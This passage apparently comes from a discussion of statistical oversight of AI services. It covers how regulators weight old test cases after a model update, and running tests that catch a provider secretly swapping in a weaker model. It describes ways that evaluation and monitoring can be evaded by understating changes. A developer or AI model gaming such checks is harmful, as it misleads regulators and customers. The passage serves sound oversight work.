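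A compromise is to halve the weight of old cases at each update. A safe service would then have an effective record of about 20,000 cases and pass about 80% of the time, and the regulator would almost certainly notice the decline within the first month. Halving is only a convention, and a regulator should give old cases less weight after a major change than after a minor one. The developer knows best how large the change was, but has a reason to call it minor. Chugg and colleagues mention recent work that uses running tests to protect customers from an AI provider who secretly substitutes a weaker model. Such tests don't rely on the developer's description, but they detect a change only after customers start using the new version.
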